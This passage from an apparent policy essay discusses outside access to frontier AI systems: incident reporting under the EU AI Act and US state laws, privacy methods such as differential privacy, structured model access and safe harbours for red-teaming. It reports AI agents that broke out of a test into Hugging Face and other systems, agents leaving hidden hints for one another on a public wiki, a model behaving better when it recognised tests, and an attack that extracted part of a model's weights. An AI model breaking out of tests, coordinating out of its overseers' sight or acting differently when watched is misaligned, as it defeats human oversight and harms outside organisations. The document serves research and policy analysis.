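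Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers incidents during tests. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, thinks the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside it. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points out that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty applies to models already on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report the breach, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

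The best argument for a duty to report the Hugging Face breach is that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that this model was already available in Europe. The argument would not apply to a breach involving only unreleased models, even though developers may give those models the fewest safeguards.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, and Commission officials say the company told them about it before the public knew. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no report on another case, in which outside researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

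By mid-October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. The AI Office's first information requests, made on August 29, don't settle that question. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the safety questions in those requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market.

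American state laws have a similar weakness. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm, according to Arnold and Llerena. For the fourth, a model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach arguably didn't meet all these conditions. They propose that companies report events likely to change what governments or the public know about a risk. This seems a better rule, because a company could report an event before establishing that a model had deceived anyone, and the early report would help investigators find out whether it had.

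### Usage data as an early warning

Supporters of platform-style access can object that harmful use and dangerous capability aren't so easy to separate. If a model can help someone attack a company, customers will eventually ask it to, and their attempts will appear in the developer's records. Researchers who studied those records might notice the danger before a disaster.

There is good evidence that platform-style data can reveal dangers of frontier AI. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) said it had noticed suspicious use of its Claude models in September 2025. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company learned from its customers' activity that its model could carry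 out much of a real attack, and access to some of its logs would have let outsiders check that conclusion.

Another case shows that outsiders can sometimes find warning signs without access to a company's records. Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki to leave results and hints for one another. Four researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The researchers could do this because the wiki was public, and they would have found nothing if the agents had used only OpenAI's internal systems.

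However, public use is a poor guide to a model's full ability. A company's safeguards block many dangerous requests, so its records may show a refusal where the model would have succeeded without them. For the July test, OpenAI switched off the software that normally blocks high-risk hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, as its first statement explained (OpenAI, 2026). The model that did most of the damage had no public users, so there was no public-use data on it.

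Rare events are also easy to miss in a sample. Suppose researchers receive a week of records from 50,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT users. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 75 of those users would show signs of suicidal planning, which is enough to study. But if one agent run in a million ends in a break-in, a random sample of 50,000 runs would have only about a 5% chance of including a break-in.

Reviewing all the data would cost more than a university could pay. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaviour, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Küsters adds that even a company monitoring millions of records can struggle to turn warning signs into useful alerts, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones.

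The objection is therefore right about misuse of released models, but platform-style access still wouldn't give adequate warning of dangers from the models themselves. The clearest warnings before the July breach were also a kind of usage data, but they came from OpenAI's internal use of its agents. An outsider would have needed the alerts from May and June and an explanation of why staff let the test continue, neither of which would have appeared in data about ChatGPT's customers.

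## Whether outsiders can be given access without harm to privacy or security

Outsiders who study AI might want a developer to give them records of people's conversations and access to the model itself. Leaked conversations can expose someone's illness or debts, while anyone who downloads a leaked model may be able to remove its safeguards and run it. It helps to consider these risks separately because a measure that reduces one may do nothing about the other.

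### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users so that academics could study them. It had replaced each user's name with a number. Within days, reporters at the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for local gardeners and for people who shared her surname.

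Conversations with a chatbot are usually longer than searches and reveal more. Someone who wants help with a complaint to their employer may paste in the whole letter. Software can delete the names, but the writer may still be identifiable from other details, such as being the only night-shift pharmacist in a small town and having a daughter with a rare disease.

AI has also made people easier to identify. In 2025 Anthropic published interviews in which its chatbot asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications. In some cases, this was enough to identify the person.

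The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on what counts as anonymous. According to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*, the draft uses three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something about them from it. Data that fails one criterion needs further analysis but isn't automatically personal. Full chat logs would probably fail all three.

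Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that, under the draft, data that is personal for one organisation can be anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone from it. Whether data is anonymous therefore depends partly on who receives it and what else they can look up.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Imagine two databases that are identical except that one includes your data and the other doesn't. A method is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely with one database as with the other. Formally, for any such databases D and D′ and any set of results S, the method M must satisfy:

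Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller value of the number ε (epsilon) gives people stronger privacy protection. Before publishing a count, a company can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero.

Suppose OpenAI samples 50,000 ChatGPT users in one week and finds that 75 show signs of suicidal planning. A researcher also wants the count for one small town, which is 4. The table shows the range in which each published count would fall 95% of the time.

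| ε | Most that one person can change the chance of any result | Published count when the truth is 75 | Published count when the truth is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 72 to 78 | 1 to 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 45 to 105 | −26 to 34 |

With ε at 0.1, the researcher gets a rough idea of the overall rate but learns almost nothing about the town. The noise doesn't grow with the sample, so a count of 7,500 among five million users would usually be off by less than half a percent. For the same reason, Facebook's noisy data for Social Science One was more useful for broad patterns than for small groups.

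The protection weakens with each question. If the researcher asks 20 questions at ε = 0.1 and one person's data could affect every answer, the total ε is 2, and that person's data could make some combination of answers up to 7.4 times as likely. Someone has to set a limit on the total ε and stop answering once researchers reach it. The company must also count each person only once, or a user with 40 such conversations could shift the result by 40.

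Differential privacy suits questions such as how often ChatGPT refers people in distress to a crisis line. It's much less useful to a psychologist who needs to read what ChatGPT told those people.

### Secure rooms, statistics and donations

An outside psychologist might work in a physical secure room or in a secure processing environment like those the DSA's rules describe, and staff can check the results before releasing them. These precautions make leaks less likely, but the psychologist is still a stranger reading private material, such as a teenager's account of self-harm.

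EU law lets platforms share personal data with vetted researchers in some cases. The European Commission's rules don't require platforms to anonymise the data first. Under recital 30 of those rules, a regulator's request gives the platform a legal basis for sharing personal data. The researchers need their own legal basis and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data.

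A developer can publish statistics about conversations instead of showing anyone the conversations themselves. Anthropic's system, Clio, uses a Claude model to summarise each conversation without private details. It then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Staff who use Clio see a description of each remaining group, such as "help with job applications", and its size.

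Outsiders have to trust the developer's categories and calculations, much as they do with OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. One solution would be to let a researcher define, say, a harmful answer without reading anyone's messages. The developer's software would apply the definition to the conversations and release only counts with random noise added, and an auditor would check a sample of the classifications.

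Users can also donate their own chats. For *WildChat*, Wenting Zhao and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share what they typed, and collected a million conversations. In the EU, people can request their personal data from a company and pass it to a researcher, so donation doesn't always need the developer's cooperation.

People who donate their chats choose to take part, so they may not be typical. Someone who confided in ChatGPT during a breakdown is probably less likely to share the conversation than someone who asked it for recipes. Donated chats are therefore useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Donors also can't consent for the friends and relatives they mention.

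### What Europe's privacy regulators have said

In September 2026 the EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines cover moderation, advertising, recommendation software, children and risk assessments. They have no section on data access under Article 40, although they seemed the natural place to explain what researchers may do with personal data.

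The guidelines address researcher access only indirectly, by calling on the DSA's national Coordinators and privacy regulators to consult each other when their work overlaps. A Coordinator that wants help with a request for chat logs therefore still relies mainly on the Commission's rules for vetted researchers, which leave privacy regulators free to enforce the GDPR.

Mondaq's *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines For Use Of Personal Data For Scientific Research* describes the six-factor test for what counts as research in the EDPB's draft guidelines of April 2026. The factors include a methodical approach, ethical standards, results that others can verify and independent researchers. Researchers should anonymise the data, or replace names with codes, whenever they can still answer their question that way. Such data would be enough to count crisis referrals, but might not be enough for a close reading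 of the conversations.

Meta told the EDPB that this draft puts data protection ahead of scientific freedom. It asked the board to accept secure environments and contracts that forbid re-identification as adequate safeguards. It also wanted the board to confirm that platforms and researchers under Article 40 are usually each responsible for their own use of personal data. That would protect Meta if a researcher mishandled data, but it might also make platforms less nervous about sharing it.

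### Google's challenge over search data

Google and the European Commission are in court over how far a company can rely on privacy to resist sharing data. The case concerns the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology companies, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified how Google must share the data and confirmed that chatbots with a search function can receive it too.

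Google had offered rivals a dataset of searches since 2024, but hardly any took it. In *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, Rijo (2026) explains that Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), this rule removed more than 99% of distinct searches and 42% of all searches by volume. Common searches such as "weather Paris" remained in the dataset, but rivals most needed data on rare searches, which are also the most likely to identify someone.

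The Commission's method removes searches that contain words used by fewer than 50 people, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. It can apparently miss unusual combinations of common words. To deal with the remaining risk, the Commission also bars recipients from trying to identify users or linking the data to other records. Recipients must keep the data in a separate processing environment, and outside auditors will check on them.

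The Commission concluded that all these protections together make the people who typed the searches anonymous to Google's rivals, though not to Google. It did not treat people named in the searches as anonymous, so the GDPR still covers information about them. Chat logs would have the same problem on a larger scale, since people often ask chatbots about their families, colleagues and former partners.

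Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the order. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's complaint that it must share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization". Google has a commercial reason to protect its data, but TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative* reports that Brave, which runs a competing search engine, agreed that the Commission's April draft did not protect users from being identified.

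The Commission then tightened the draft. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* describes changes to the scope of the data and the anonymisation techniques, and the new requirement for a separate environment. The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in a post that the final method meets its goals for both privacy and usefulness. He discloses that the Commission has paid him for work several times, but not for writing the post.

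Google also asked the court for interim relief, reportedly to suspend the order while the case continues. To get it, Google must show that it has a credible case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours a suspension. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that nobody can recall data once Google has shared it, but that EU courts have so far refused to suspend DMA duties. As of November 2, the court had given no date for a ruling. If the order stands, sharing must begin by January 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access*.

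If Google won its challenge to the DMA order, it would be harder to require AI companies to release large collections of supposedly anonymous chats. A win would affect Article 40 of the DSA less, because that article lets vetted researchers receive personal data for one approved project under strict controls. The DMA order requires Google to share data about millions of people with commercial rivals who want to improve their products, so it needs stronger anonymisation.

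The case also raises the question of which authority has the last word. European Law Blog discusses what would happen if Google followed every instruction but a national privacy regulator still thought people were identifiable. The DMA bars national authorities from contradicting the Commission's decisions, but it also requires Google to comply with the GDPR when carrying them out. A legislature that opens chat logs to researchers could avoid this dispute by specifying in advance which authority decides.

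### Three levels of access to a model

Privacy matters less when a researcher tests a model, because the researcher can write the prompts. The main concern is what the researcher could learn or take. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access.

With "black-box" access, outsiders can send the model prompts and read its answers. This is enough to check whether a chatbot gives the wrong polling date, treats people with foreign names differently or refuses to help with a weapon. But even if 10,000 prompts produce no dangerous answer, the next one might.

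"Grey-box" access lets outsiders see some of a model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Two models might both refuse to help with a cyberattack, even though one had a 99% chance of refusing and the other 55%. Their answers would look the same, but the probabilities would show that the second model's safeguard was close to failing.

Full, or "white-box", access lets outsiders examine a model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. They can find out what the model could do without its safeguards, and investigate whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests, which an outsider who sees only the model's answers could not do. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

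Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. Without them, an auditor may repeat tests the developer has already done or miss a weakness its engineers know about.

Later proposals have tried to specify how much access evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Jacob Charnock and several colleagues, considers access to the model together with information about it and time to do the work. Two weeks with the model's weights and no documentation could be less useful than two months with partial access and good documentation.

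The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This includes access to the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In practice, access varies by company. METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to judge whether the company's safety claims match its records. They generally can't see the architecture of its models, so they are less well placed to examine exactly how a model works.

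### Examining a model without taking a copy

In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers copies of its LLaMA language model. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Rejecting later applicants would not have undone the leak.

Structured access reduces the risk of a model's weights leaking by keeping them on the developer's computers. An evaluator who wants to study the model's internal activity sends code to the developer's system, which runs it on the model and returns only the agreed kinds of results. The system logs each request and can block large downloads. Casper and colleagues point out that this can give auditors most of the benefits of full access without giving them a copy of the weights.

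But results can leak information about the weights too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending ordinary API requests and analysing the word probabilities they obtained. One layer is a small part of a model, but the attack shows that a developer has to control what evaluators can export as well as where the weights are stored.

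Tight controls can also spoil the research. If evaluators may run only tools that the developer has approved, they have to ask before testing a new method, and the request may reveal what they suspect. A better arrangement would let them run their own code on a machine with no internet connection. A security specialist would inspect the results, but managers would have no chance to remove unfavorable findings.

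A sensible rule would be to give outsiders the least risky access that can answer their question. Someone studying how a model answers questions about elections rarely needs its weights. A government evaluator testing whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities may need to retrain it, and could do so at the developer's site. Giving six more people supervised access adds some risk, but much less than giving each of them a copy of the model.

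Test transcripts that could help someone make a weapon also need protection. Evaluators can publish the model's score and a general description of the method, and give the transcripts only to the developer and the responsible government agency.

### Testing without the company's permission

Anyone with an account can already test a released chatbot, so some research requires no new access. But testing safeguards often means breaking the terms of service. If a doctor running a study sent a chatbot 2,000 disguised requests for dangerous medical advice, the company's software could reasonably flag her as an abuser and close her account halfway through.

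*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for outside researchers who test AI systems. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, and give those who lose their accounts a fair way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

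Criminals could pose as researchers to get access. Requiring approval in advance makes this harder, and a safe harbour need not protect someone who steals user data or uses a model's dangerous answer to harm people. But the trusted body that gives approval could also turn away journalists and independent researchers, so the appeal process matters for applicants without a university affiliation.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other colleagues, also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports to every developer affected. Sharing reports would help because a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

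The EU's code of practice contains the broadest protection so far. Companies that sign it agree not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators over their tests or findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary, and companies set the criteria for which evaluators get access, so it may not protect a researcher who simply opens an account.

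Some companies invite outsiders to test particular safeguards. OpenAI has offered rewards to selected testers who could defeat its models' protections against biological misuse, but it made them sign confidentiality agreements. Confidentiality is reasonable for instructions that could help make a weapon, though it also means the public may never learn how easily the safeguards failed. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects only people testing the systems of companies that adopt it.

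Legislatures have done less. California's SB 53 protects a developer's employees who report serious dangers, but not outsiders who test its models. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It thought the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control of their own services, which an exemption wouldn't change. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce child abuse images. Without that authorisation, testers who created such images could be committing a crime.

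A broad statutory safe harbour would place little burden on companies, since they would not have to hand over any data or weights. It would be most useful for harms that appear in a chatbot's answers. It would not have helped outsiders investigate the model behind the Hugging Face breach, because none of them had an account with access to it.
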